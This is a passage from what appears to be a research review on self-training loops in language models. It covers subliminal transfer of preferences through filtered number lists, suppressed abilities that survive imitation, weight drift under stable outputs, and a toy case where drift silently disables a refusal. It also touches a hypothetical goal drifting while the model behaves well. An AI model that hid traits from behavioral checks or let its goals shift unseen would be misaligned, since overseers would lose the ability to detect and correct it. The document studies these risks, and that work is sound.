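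It is less clear whether a shared random start helps once the models have moved apart. It helped in Pythia, but Tang and colleagues detected no benefit in OLMo. The Pythia medians also combine several animals in different proportions. For dogs alone, the median gain was 49.0 points for the same model, 10.4 for models with the same random start, and 5.6 for models that shared neither start nor order. The drop is still large, but 5.6 is well above the pooled figure of 0.8.

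Some other results agree. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number lists. After training on these lists, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. Llama, a model from a different developer, named cats in only a few percent of its answers after training on the same lists, though that was up from none in 1,000 answers beforehand. The comparison used one training run per setting.

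Blank and colleagues suggest why transfer between models is weak. They study steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction. For instance, they found that adding a model's own owl vector can make it better at predicting number lists written by an owl-loving copy of itself. This worked less reliably across models, and OLMo's own vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists. They propose that a steering vector has some effects common to many models and others specific to one model's weights, and that number lists mostly carry the specific effects, which another model can't use.

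Tang and colleagues also tested students that write ordinary text and train on the teacher's full probabilities for every next token. Students that started from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. But a teacher that likes bears gives "bear" a higher probability in many places, and a student can learn that directly, whatever its weights. In a version of this training that kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed 43 animal words. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but almost none from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model. Shared weights seem to matter most when the training signal doesn't contain the trait directly.

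These models are small and have mild preferences, and in Pythia the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined. The results still show that transfer does not require shared weights, but sharing them at the time of imitation makes it much stronger when the student learns from sampled number lists.

### Traces of how the trait got there

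If imitation brings a student's weights closer to its teacher's, the student might inherit internal details as well as the trait. Hadley and Gultepe looked for such details by creating the same preferences in two ways. They gave some teachers an instruction saying that the teacher loved an animal. In others, they added a steering vector for that animal at a single layer (14 in a small Gemma model and 21 in a Llama model). Students trained on number lists from either kind of teacher came to prefer the animal.

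The researchers then measured how training had changed the students' internal activity. They plot an example in which two students both learned to prefer cats. The student of the steered teacher had learned to add something close to the teacher's steering vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had applied it. The student of the instructed teacher showed no such peak, although its preference was comparable or stronger. The researchers also froze the student's weights and trained only a single vector on the lists. This passed on the preference when the lists came from steered teachers, but not reliably when they came from instructed ones. The lists therefore contained information about both the preference and how it had been put into the teacher.

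Blank and colleagues disagree with Hadley and Gultepe about instructed teachers. In their experiments, an instruction to love an animal acted much like a steering vector, and students learned a similar vector. Replacing the student's activity along that vector with the original model's activity removed more than half of the acquired preference. The teams used different models and measured their vectors differently. Hadley and Gultepe derived their vectors from the model's responses to requests for information about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues measured how the instruction changed the teacher's activity as it prepared to write numbers. These differences may explain why only one team found a match, but not why training a single vector on the instructed teachers' lists failed.

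Both teams agree about steered teachers. Blank and colleagues went further and steered some teachers with random vectors, which have no recognizable meaning. The students still learned an internal change aligned with their teacher's, without acquiring any trait that a person could name. A self-training loop could likewise pass on internal features that no list of behavioral traits would include. The vectors did affect the teachers' outputs, though, because otherwise the students would have had nothing in the text to learn from.

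Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the original model's weights before making both teacher and student from it. The students' preferences then shifted 1.9 times as much as without the noise in Gemma, and 1.3 times as much in Llama. This suggests that the signal depends largely on accidental connections, which the student can use because it shares them with the teacher. Noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and the number nine. The evidence comes from only two models, about eight animals and one way of adding noise.

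### A model that hides its Korean

Subliminal learning makes a student resemble its teacher in ways the training text doesn't show. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) reports a case where a student learned to match its teacher's outputs but stayed different internally.

The researchers trained one model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English. They call the second model the oracle, because it is what a perfect method for deleting Korean from the first would produce. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on both Korean and English text, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. For comparison, they trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the oracle in the same way.

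All three models now responded to Korean as if they had never learned it. The researchers then trained each of them on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the model that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. The result was the same in a second experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

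A calculation with two weights shows how an ability can disappear from a model's outputs yet remain easy to recover. Suppose a model's skill at Korean is the product a × b, where a is how strongly an early layer detects Korean grammar and b is how strongly a later layer uses the result. The bilingual model has a = 2 and b = 0.5, so its skill is 1. Gradient descent toward a skill of 0 changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other, so b falls much faster than a. In the limit of small steps, a² − b² stays constant, so training ends with b = 0 and a at about 1.94, which leaves the detector almost intact but unused.

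When training on Korean resumes starts, the skill grows at a rate proportional to a² + b², which is now 3.75. In a new model with a = 0.1 and b = 0, that sum is 0.01, so the new model starts learning 375 times more slowly, even though both models have a skill of exactly 0. Real networks are much more complicated, but the example shows why imitation can leave the detector in place. Once b is zero, changing a has no effect on the output, so imitation training doesn't change a.

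Lee and colleagues' result fits the earlier derivation, although the approximation doesn't apply because the bilingual model and the oracle had learned from different text and their weights were probably far apart. However far apart two models are, a step of plain gradient descent is still Jᵀ times the push that the loss puts on the outputs. When the outputs match, the push is zero and the student stops moving, whatever its weights are. A student therefore stops near its teacher if it starts near it, but may otherwise stop far away.

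Lee and colleagues also varied how much of the old model survived. They suppressed the unwanted ability with a standard method, shrank all the weights by some fraction and added random noise, then trained the damaged model to imitate the suppressed version. The more they damaged the weights, the more slowly the model relearned the ability, and the more training it needed to recover its other skills. For Korean, this trade-off was roughly linear. Hadley and Gultepe's noise had the opposite effect on inheritance because they added the same noise to teacher and student, so the two still shared their weights.

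The experiment is limited as evidence about fixed outputs because the outputs were close only in KL divergence, so some Korean might have survived among the unlikely tokens. The random-start model matched the oracle by the same measure and relearned slowly, so that measure can't distinguish a hidden ability from an absent one. The experiment also tested skills rather than motives. A motive might survive in the same way if it depends on several parts of a network and training disables only the last of them, but the researchers didn't test this.

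For people who think motivations are dispositions, the hidden Korean is a real case where it matters whether a model's dispositions include how it responds to training.

### What this means for each kind of loop

None of these experiments ran a self-training loop to a fixed point, but each resembles one round of some loop.

In an accumulating loop, each generation starts as an exact copy of its teacher, so training on the teacher's unfiltered text changes the weights only through sampling noise, and nothing pushes the model to remove what it already contains. If later training suppressed an ability or preference the model had learned, as with the Korean, the loop can run for many rounds without erasing what is left. Filtering the text does push on the weights, but only on those that affect the filtered outputs. Steady outputs in an accumulating loop are therefore weak evidence that an earlier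 tendency is gone.

The top row of Tang and colleagues' table describes a setup close to one round of a resetting loop. The teacher is a modified copy of a base model, and the student is a fresh copy of the same base trained on the teacher's text. Subliminal learning is strongest under these conditions. A preference can pass from one generation to the next even if someone reads all the training text and removes every mention of it. The preference still shows up in behavioral tests, since the student will name its favorite animal when asked.

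As long as the approximation holds, one round of complete training in a resetting loop passes on the part of Δ that shows in the teacher's outputs on the training prompts and loses the rest. A second round on the same prompts loses nothing more, because everything that remains of Δ shows in those outputs. If training stops early, traits that show only faintly in the outputs weaken with each round. If each student acquires 90 percent of its teacher's strength in a trait, the trait falls to about 35 percent of its original strength after ten rounds. If each student acquires half, it falls to about 0.1 percent. Anything already hidden in the base model persists, because every generation starts again from the base weights.

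If each generation starts from new random weights, then like Lee and colleagues' random-start student, it learns what its teacher's outputs show and does not pick up most of a suppressed ability such as the Korean. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that some unmentioned preferences could still get through, though their students had trained on ordinary text before the number lists. The accidental connections that carry most of the signal between copies of one model also differ in every generation. A steering vector that one generation had learned would therefore have no particular meaning in the next, even if the two gave the same outputs.

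## How internals can change while outputs stay the same

When a model in an accumulating loop trains on unfiltered text, the average update to its weights is zero. The weights can still change, and some of those changes may never show in the outputs.

### Why the average push is zero

Training on a sample x changes each weight in the direction that makes x more probable. Write ∇ for the list of derivatives with respect to the weights. The push from x is then ∇ log p(x). If the samples come from the model's own distribution p, the average push is

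Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because the derivative of log p is the derivative of p, divided by p. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for any weights. Training on a sample raises that output's probability and lowers the combined probability of the others. When every output appears in proportion to its probability, these changes cancel.

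Suppose a model simulates a biased coin, and its only weight is a logit that currently gives heads a probability of 0.7. A sampled head raises the logit by 0.3, and a sampled tail lowers it by 0.7. Heads are more common but change the logit less, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

Researchers in reinforcement learning know this result as the expected grad-log-prob lemma. OpenAI's *Extra Material* uses it to show that rewards received before an action can be ignored when training adjusts that action's probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, prove it for a language model's complete answers, and point out that several common practices can break it. The coin shows how:

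- If the developer records only the likeliest output, every sample is a head and every push is +0.3.
- If a filter discards a third of the tails, the average push is about +0.08.
- Some training programs average the loss over the tokens in each answer, which reduces the weight of long answers. If "tails" took two tokens and "heads" one, the average push would be about +0.1, toward the shorter answer.

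The pushes also cancel only while the student has the weights that produced the samples. Once the student has moved, the average push points back toward its teacher's distribution for the rest of the round. In the next round, that student becomes the teacher, and the average push points back toward its distribution instead.

### What still moves the weights

Real training uses a finite sample. A hundred flips of the coin might give 74 heads, and a student that trains on them long enough will end up assigning heads a probability of 0.74. A student that starts from its teacher's weights and trains on the teacher's full probabilities avoids this sampling error, because the gradient is then zero on each input.

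One round of training on a model's own samples can visibly change its behavior. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, write about 5 million tokens without a prompt, then trained it on this text 40 times. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests rose for 20 to 30 passes and stayed up. The researchers think such training brings out abilities the model already had. However, they removed very short texts and any that overlapped with the tests, and in some runs they made the sampling more or less random than the model's own probabilities. Forty passes also give a model time to fit chance features of one sample. Still, this is about as close to unfiltered self-training as experiments come.

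Weight decay also moves weights, whether or not the outputs depend on them. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) studied its effect when the gradients are almost entirely noise, which is roughly the situation of a model that trains on its own samples. The weights coming into one unit form a vector, which noise lengthens and decay shortens until the two effects balance. The vector's length then stays steady, but its direction keeps turning, and the direction determines which patterns the unit responds to.

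Their model implies that AdamW, a common variant of Adam, multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the overlap with the original direction falls to 37 percent after 10,000 steps. With the learning rate of 0.000001 that Alemohammad and colleagues used, the same drop would take 10 million steps. These figures assume that the weights follow a pure random walk. In a real network, training on the teacher's text would counteract any change in direction that altered the outputs.

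The optimizer can also move weights when the average push on them is zero. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) proves that in a class of simple problems, Adam reaches the right answer only if the data are symmetrically distributed. The coin's pushes are lopsided, with many small ones upward and a few large ones downward. An extreme version of Adam, with no memory of earlier steps, moves a weight by the same amount whatever the size of the push. If it updated after every flip, it would move the logit up 70 percent of the time and down 30 percent, so the logit would drift toward heads. Large batches make the pushes more symmetric, and real Adam averages over many steps, so the effect should usually be much smaller.

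Rounding mostly has the opposite effect and keeps weights from changing. Many developers store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. As *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains, any update smaller than 1/512 of a weight is lost to rounding. An update of 0.00001 can't change a weight larger than about 0.004, and 88 percent of the weights in one part of a robot-control model are larger than that. A loop that stores its weights only in this format could reach a weight fixed point just because its updates were too small to change the stored values. *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy* (2026) describes an alternative, stochastic rounding, which gives even a tiny update some chance of changing the weight.

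According to *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), developers more often keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits and use a rounded copy for calculation. The master copy can then change without changing the rounded one. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B, where a rounded copy generates the text and only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of its weights changed at each step. If the learning rate decays toward zero, the rounded copy eventually freezes, so the outputs stay exactly constant while training continues to change the master copy.

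### Two weights with one output

Rounding hides small changes, but a flat direction can hide large ones. The smallest network with a flat direction has one input x, one hidden unit and two weights:

y = w₂ · w₁ · x

The settings (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) both give y = x. For an input of 1, the hidden unit's activity is 2 in the first network and 1 in the second.

Suppose that the network trains on x = 1, and that its output exceeds the target by e. Gradient descent on half the squared error changes the weights to

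w₁ − ηe·w₂ and w₂ − ηe·w₁

Squaring and subtracting, the terms that contain e only once cancel, which leaves

new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (w₁² − w₂²)

The error e brings the two weights closer in size regardless of its sign, so errors that average to zero still have a lasting effect.

In an example far noisier than real training, a fixed teacher gives noisy targets around 1, so the product of the weights stays near 1, and ηe is 0.1 or −0.1 at each step. Each step multiplies the difference of squares by 0.99, so 100 steps multiply it by 0.366. If the weights start at (2, 0.5), the difference falls from 3.75 to 1.37, and the weights end at about (1.38, 0.73). The average output is the same as before, but the hidden activity has dropped by almost a third.

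Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a general version for any network in which multiplying one group of weights and dividing another by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged. Language models contain such pairs, often in the key and query matrices, which control how strongly each word draws on earlier ones. How w₁² − w₂² changes depends on the kind of noise. It stays constant with no noise and very small steps, shrinks to zero with noise from randomly drawn samples (faster if there is weight decay), and drifts randomly without limit when independent noise is added to each weight.

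The second kind of movement stops once the two weights are equal in size, because further sampling noise doesn't separate them. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) calls such a resting point a noise equilibrium. So an accumulating loop can settle by itself along such a direction, though perhaps long after its outputs have stopped changing.

The product of the weights has no such resting point of its own. In the example, a fixed teacher holds it near 1. If each generation becomes the next teacher, the errors center on the current product, whatever its value. Suppose each generation takes a single step, with ηe equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1. The average change in each weight is zero, but the product grows by an average of 1 percent per step because the two weights' changes multiply. After 100 steps the product averages 2.7, though it varies widely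 between runs. Keeping the outputs in place over many generations therefore requires a fixed reference, such as the share of real data in the loops of Bertrand and colleagues or a return to the base model in every round.

### How far representations can move

With one hidden unit, the only freedom is a change of scale. Larger networks have much more. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution of a two-layer network that, like the example, only multiplies and adds. If W₁ and W₂ are its two tables of weights, the network computes W₂W₁x. Any invertible matrix Q gives another network with the same outputs:

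(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The hidden layer now contains QW₁x, which can be a rotated, stretched or skewed version of the original. The hidden layer can also carry information about features of the input that the task ignores, as long as the second layer cancels it out. Together, these changes allow almost any hidden representation. The researchers illustrated this with a network that places items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that still solved the task perfectly but made the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

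They then let the weights drift at random among the solutions. A linear decoder that could read the hidden layer at the start soon failed, though the outputs never changed. Part of this failure comes only from a change of coordinates, and converting the decoder's weights would fix it. But the information about ignored features can change too, and no conversion can recover information the hidden layer has lost.

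In networks with nonlinear units, internal activity can also change while the outputs stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until its activity on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels stayed the same for the whole training set, although its probabilities may have changed. Other changes preserve the outputs exactly, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding a unit with no outgoing weights, which can respond to anything without affecting the outputs.

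These results show which solutions exist. Braun and colleagues make no assumption about how a network is trained, and they devised the random walk themselves, so it doesn't show that training would take the same path. They also found a reason why training might favor some solutions, which is that small random errors in the weights affect the output more when the weights are large. In the two-weight network, the average squared output error caused by these disturbances is nearly proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 4.25 for (2, 0.5) and 2 for (1, 1). In the larger network, the solutions that best withstand errors in the weights all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which the task determines, and they differ only by rotations and reflections. Requiring robustness to input noise or good performance on new data doesn't narrow the solutions in this way.

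This partly supports the view that outputs fix internals. Sampling noise and weight decay also favor balanced, modest weights, so trained networks may have far less freedom than the elephant examples suggest. But the internals can still be rotated without changing the outputs, and all rotations are equally robust.

### Drift that continues

Representational drift is long-term change in a network's representations while its performance stays stable. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, showed that ordinary training noise can cause it by itself. Their network learns to reproduce its input, sees one random example at a time, and continues training with weight decay after it has learned the task. The best solutions form a continuous surface in weight space, and as noise moves the weights along it, the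 hidden representations rotate.

The drift arises in two stages. Each example knocks the weights slightly off the surface, and later training pulls them back. On the surface itself, the pushes from single examples have no component along it. Slightly off the surface they do, and no force reverses that movement, so it accumulates as a random walk. Because the drift needs one disturbance on top of another, it depends steeply on the learning rate η. For inputs with n independent features and weight decay γ, the rate per step is

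D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / [16(1 − γ)]

Halving the learning rate makes the drift eight times slower. For ten features, a learning rate of 0.005 and a decay of 0.04, the formula implies that a representation needs more than 200 billion steps to turn by about one radian. At a learning rate of 0.1, it needs about 28 million. Drift from this source can therefore occur but be too slow to matter within any practical number of rounds.

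Representations of common inputs drift more slowly than those of rare ones. If one input makes up half of the training examples, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's formulas imply that its representation drifts a little less than half as fast as the others. If large language models behave similarly, their least stable representations would be those of unusual situations, which testers are least likely to check.

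Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found that drift can also come from parts of the input that a network has learned to ignore. In the simplest of the four kinds of network studied, an example disturbs the weights only if it contains both relevant and irrelevant features, because the update multiplies the two. The irrelevant features therefore add noise to the representation of the relevant ones, even though they don't affect the output. In that network, doubling the variance of the irrelevant features makes the drift about four times faster. Consistent with this, in an experiment on images of digits, the drift disappeared when the network had nothing to ignore because it had enough output units to represent the whole input.

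Pashakhanloo also trained a nonlinear network to report a position on a ring. Each hidden unit came to respond to one stretch of the ring. With further training, the units came to respond to different stretches, but the overall pattern of similarity between the network's representations of positions stayed the same.

Activity in animal brains also drifts while performance stays stable. By following the same neurons for weeks or months, researchers have found gradual changes in the hippocampus, the visual cortex and other regions. In the piriform cortex, which processes smells, the pattern of activity for an odor changes over days, yet the animal still identifies the odor. The patterns for familiar odors drift more slowly, as Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model predicts. The cause of drift is less clear in brains, because connections between neurons also change without learning. Pashakhanloo's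 calculations suggest a way to distinguish the two causes, because random changes in the connections should make a representation drift equally fast in all directions, while noise from learning generally should not. These findings show that stable behavior doesn't need stable activity, but they concern perception and performance, so they provide little evidence about whether an animal's goals can change unnoticed.

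The artificial networks in these studies are small, most of them are linear, and all of them learn from a fixed source of data rather than from their own output. In a self-training loop, the training data would change as the model changed, so the outputs could drift as well. In a resetting loop, like the supervised ones of Roe and colleagues, drift cannot accumulate in the weights.

### When a change inside is a change of goal

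Most of the internal changes described so far are recodings, like the doubled and halved weights. If a model's hidden layer rotates and every later layer adjusts to match, the model hasn't acquired a new goal. A representationalist can agree, because a state that represents a friend's interests in new coordinates still represents those interests and has the same effects.

Recoding leaves everything else unchanged only if every part of the network that reads the representation adjusts to match. Training makes this adjustment only where a mismatch causes errors on the training data. Suppose the two-weight network has a third weight, w₃ = 0.5, that matters only for a rare kind of request. The output for these requests is w₃ · w₁ · x, and the model refuses if it is above 0.8. At the start, w₁ = 2 and x = 1, so the output is 1 and the model refuses. The loop's training text never includes such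 a request. As noise brings w₁ down to 1.38, w₂ rises to compensate, but w₃ receives no gradient and stays at 0.5. The output for the rare request is now 0.69, so the model no longer refuses, even though its answers to everything in the training text are the same on average.

This model's measured behavior was stable, but its outputs were never at a fixed point. A dispositionalist and a representationalist could both say that something about its motivations may have changed, because it now acts differently in situations that matter. Braun and colleagues similarly note that, in their linear networks, solutions that agree on all the training data can treat a new kind of input differently. Drift in the weights that leaves outputs on the training inputs unchanged is most worrying when it changes outputs on other inputs.

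Models whose outputs are the same on every input can still respond differently to further training. In the two-weight network, the learning speed, w₁² + w₂², falls from 4.25 at (2, 0.5) to about 2.4 at (1.38, 0.73). For some internal changes, the effect on later training depends on the optimizer. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares transformers, the usual design for language models, that initially differ only by an internal change of basis. They remain indistinguishable as they train under plain gradient descent, but can diverge from the first step under Adam. A difference in learning speed or basis is hardly a difference in goals, though it can lead to one if the next round of training teaches something new.

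The more serious case is an ability or motive that is present but disconnected, like the Korean that Lee and colleagues trained a model to hide. Drift can weaken it. In the simplified calculation in the previous section, the detector for Korean had a strength of 1.94 and the weight that used it was zero. If a loop's training text includes Korean inputs, noisy errors around the silent output shrink the detector, just as they balanced the two weights. With ηe = 0.1, its strength falls to about 1.17 after 100 steps, and the model would relearn Korean less than half as fast as before. With ηe = 0.001, a less exaggerated value, the same decline takes about a million steps. If the text includes no Korean, these errors don't occur, and only weight decay shrinks the detector. Hidden tendencies are therefore most likely to survive if the loop's own text never activates them.

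The network with two opposing motives that cancel on every input is harder to reach by drift. In the simplest version, one signal feeds a weight c₁ that pushes toward an action and a weight c₂ that pushes against it, so the output depends on c₁ − c₂. Any error moves the two weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, leaving c₁ + c₂ unchanged. Sampling noise therefore can't turn a small pair of opposing motives into a large one, and weight decay slowly shrinks both weights. Independent noise in each weight, which stochastic rounding can introduce, could still build up a large pair by chance.

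Carlsmith's floating goal changes from paperclips to staples while the model behaves well throughout. A rotation alone would not cause this, because if the representation of paperclips moved and everything that used it adjusted, the goal would still be paperclips. The part of the network that selects what to pursue would have to switch to the representation of staples, while the parts that answer questions about office supplies kept using both representations correctly. Training on ordinary text about paperclips and staples would keep those parts accurate, but would not keep the goal from changing.

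## What happens to models trained repeatedly on their own outputs

Calculations show that a model's internals could keep changing after its outputs settle, but they don't show that this happens in real self-training. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on its own outputs until its behavior stopped changing, then keep training it while measuring its internals. Most experiments so far have either trained until behavior settled or measured internals, but not both.

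### A theorem about loops that settle

By 2023, several researchers had found that models trained only on their own output get steadily worse, an effect known as model collapse. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a loop can settle instead if each round also includes enough real data. Their condition is

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here λ is the number of generated examples per real example, and ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type. The curvature α measures how sharply the fit to the real data worsens as the weights move away from their best values, in the direction where it worsens most slowly. L limits how much this curvature can vary between examples.

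If the best model matches the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, so more than two thirds of the training data must be real. Weights that start close enough to the best ones then converge to them over repeated rounds of training. With one generated example for every four real ones, each round shrinks the remaining distance to about a third of its previous size or less.

The condition is stricter than necessary, at least in simple cases. Suppose a model learns only the average of a bell curve. If the real average is m and the model's current average is a, the best fit to the mixture of real and generated data is (m + λa)/(1 + λ). Each round therefore multiplies the model's distance from m by λ/(1 + λ), which is less than 1 for any λ. With equal amounts of each kind of data, the error halves every round.

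Without real data, nothing corrects the model's drift. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a bell curve fitted repeatedly to samples from itself narrows to a point. With 100 samples per round, its expected width shrinks by about 0.25 percent each round, leaving about 8 percent of the original width after 1,000 rounds. With 10,000 samples per round, about 97.5 percent would remain after the same number of rounds.

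The theorem is about weights, but it assumes rather than shows that a model's internals settle along with its outputs. It requires the curvature α to be greater than zero, which means that every small change from the best weights must make the fit worse. If a model has a flat direction, changing the weights along it doesn't make the fit worse, so α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem therefore covers only models in which no other weights near the best ones give the same outputs. This is true of a bell curve, because changing its average or width always changes the curve, but not of language models, whose weights can change in many ways without changing the outputs.

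Bertrand and colleagues also ran loops with image generators, which do have flat directions, and continued each round from the saved weights. On a set of small photographs, the overall quality score of one generator stayed stable even with as many generated images as real ones. On a set of faces, it stayed stable only with fewer than one generated image for every two real ones. In both cases, two more specific measures kept moving as the images became less realistic on average but covered more of the variety in the real data. The researchers evaluated only the images, so these experiments don't show whether the weights settled.

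### Traits that fade, hold or grow

Roe and colleagues tested whether self-training strengthens a model's traits. They call the process "mostly idempotent", meaning that repeating it mostly has no further effect. Besides bliss and superstitious optimism, they gave models five other traits: hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, and a form of misalignment based on reckless financial advice. Most loops ran for fewer than ten rounds, and some for 20.

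A trait counted as growing if its average score in any round from the fourth on was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's, on a 100-point scale. This threshold was set to exceed the noise in the scoring. In loops where the models wrote free-form documents, 12 of 270 runs met it. In most other runs, the trait faded or held steady.

Bliss held steady when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 of its predecessor's answers, but usually faded when each trained on only a few dozen. This would be expected if a student trained on little text picks up only part of its teacher's trait.

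Traits rarely grew, and their growth was hard to reproduce. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples of it, but with 26 examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth round. The researchers repeated several runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the first model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. When they retrained the first model too, it grew in 1 of 170. Growth also tended to ruin the writing, and one superstitious model ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis.

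Each score averages answers to only 12 questions, and a trait could rise by 14 points without counting as growth. The main loops return to the original model in every round, but Roe and colleagues also ran some that continued from the current weights. In one set of these, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights trained on its own documents, and no trait grew significantly. They measured only the models' behavior. Measuring the internals too would have tested fairly directly whether internals change while behavior stays the same.

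The main exception to their finding was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred answers came from the latest generation and the rejected ones from the original model. When each round of training started from the previous generation, bliss and superstitious optimism grew reliably, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. Starting each round from the original model prevented nearly all of this growth.

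The biased coin from the previous section shows why. Suppose the original model gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the latest generation gives it 0.7. At the start of a round, the preferred flips come from the model in training, so their average push on the logit for heads is zero. The rejected flips come from the original model, so only half are heads. Making them less likely pushes the logit for heads upward, in proportion to 0.7 − 0.5. This push gets stronger as the model moves further from the original, so any small departure grows, which makes the original coin an unstable fixed point.

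In some runs, the trait score reached the top of the scale and leveled off. A score that can't go any higher may look like a fixed point even while training continues to push the model in the same direction.

### Text that keeps drifting

In other loops, how stable a model looks depends heavily on the measure. *Break Step* tracked the perplexity of eight small open models through loops with new random choices in each generation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. In five of the models, perplexity rose by between a third and about 100 percent over three generations.

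One of these five, StableLM-2-1.6B, nearly stopped changing in an accumulating loop, where each generation continued from the last one's weights. At the third generation, the variety of its text and its perplexity matched those in a loop that returned to the base model each time. Both measures then stayed level through the fifth generation.

Two of the other models declined into word lists and sudden changes of language, and their perplexity rose to 2.6 and 3.5 times its starting value. Their text still scored as diverse on a measure of variety because no two samples were alike, so that measure alone would not have revealed the decline.

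Some features of a model's text can also become more common while others disappear. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) tracked 17 linguistic features over eleven generations of GPT-2. Surface markers became more common, while complex syntax, such as constructions that link several clauses, tended to disappear. Across five models, the correlation between a feature's complexity and its rate of decline was 0.54. Averaging all 17 features could have hidden much of this change.

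### Measurements inside the loop

Gupte and colleagues did measure the models' internals. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, each on text it had generated itself. They did this for five generations, starting each one from the previous generation's weights. Because any further training changes a model somewhat, they also trained a copy of each model for the same number of steps on fresh human-written text as a control.

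The researchers examined the models' internal activity with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from a model's activity and rebuilds each pattern of activity by adding up a few of those features. Many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a language. If a dictionary learned from the original model rebuilds a later model's activity poorly, the representations have changed.

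The original dictionary fitted the self-trained models worse with each generation, compared with the controls. Of the three layers the researchers examined in Gemma, the early one barely changed relative to the control, the middle one changed moderately, and the late one changed a great deal.

They then trained the dictionary further on each new generation's activity. This restored most of its accuracy, so the new representations were still easy to describe with a few features at a time. But in Pythia, the information about a given concept was spread over more features. A classifier that could use only one, two or five features did worse on the self-trained model than on the control, while a classifier that used all of them did about equally well on both. In Gemma, the further training mostly fixed this, though results on some other tests of individual features were still worse.

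A rotation can spread information in this way without losing any of it. Suppose one feature responds to French and another to German. Rotating both by 45 degrees produces two features that each respond to a mixture of the languages. Together they reconstruct the activity just as well, but neither alone can identify French. The researchers adapted the old dictionary instead of making a new one, and a different dictionary might have kept the two languages separate, so the change may not be in the model.

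The models' outputs got worse throughout, so these results are not evidence that internals change while outputs stay fixed. By the fifth generation, perplexity on human-written text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. A model's predictions can't get that much worse without some internal change. Each model also had only one training run of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

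Pythia's control came closer to stabilizing. Its perplexity rose from 23.2 to about 30 in the first few generations and then leveled off. It would be interesting to know whether its representations leveled off too, even though it was training on human text. But Gupte and colleagues mainly report how much worse the dictionary did on the self-trained model than on the control, and that difference doesn't show any drift the two models shared.

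*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) also describes collapse in terms of representations, but for models that write programs. In its account, each round stretches the variation among programs more along one direction than along the others. If the leading direction stretches by 10 percent more than the next one each round, the ratio of their variances grows 2.6-fold in five rounds. However, the method that turns programs into representations stays the same throughout, so it detects only changes in the programs. The network that wrote them could have changed in other ways.

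Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured behavior and internal activity on the same prompts. They gave three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for owls and passed it on through filtered lists of numbers for ten generations, training a fresh copy of the original model each time. The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first generation of students and 21.1 percent in the tenth. After the first generation, the preference lost about a tenth of its strength per generation.

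An internal measure of the preference leveled off while the behavior continued to fade. Internals and behavior can therefore change at different rates, but this result doesn't show internals changing after behavior has settled. The loop also restarted from the original weights each round, so it couldn't show whether hidden changes build up.

### How a harmless cue removes the fixed point

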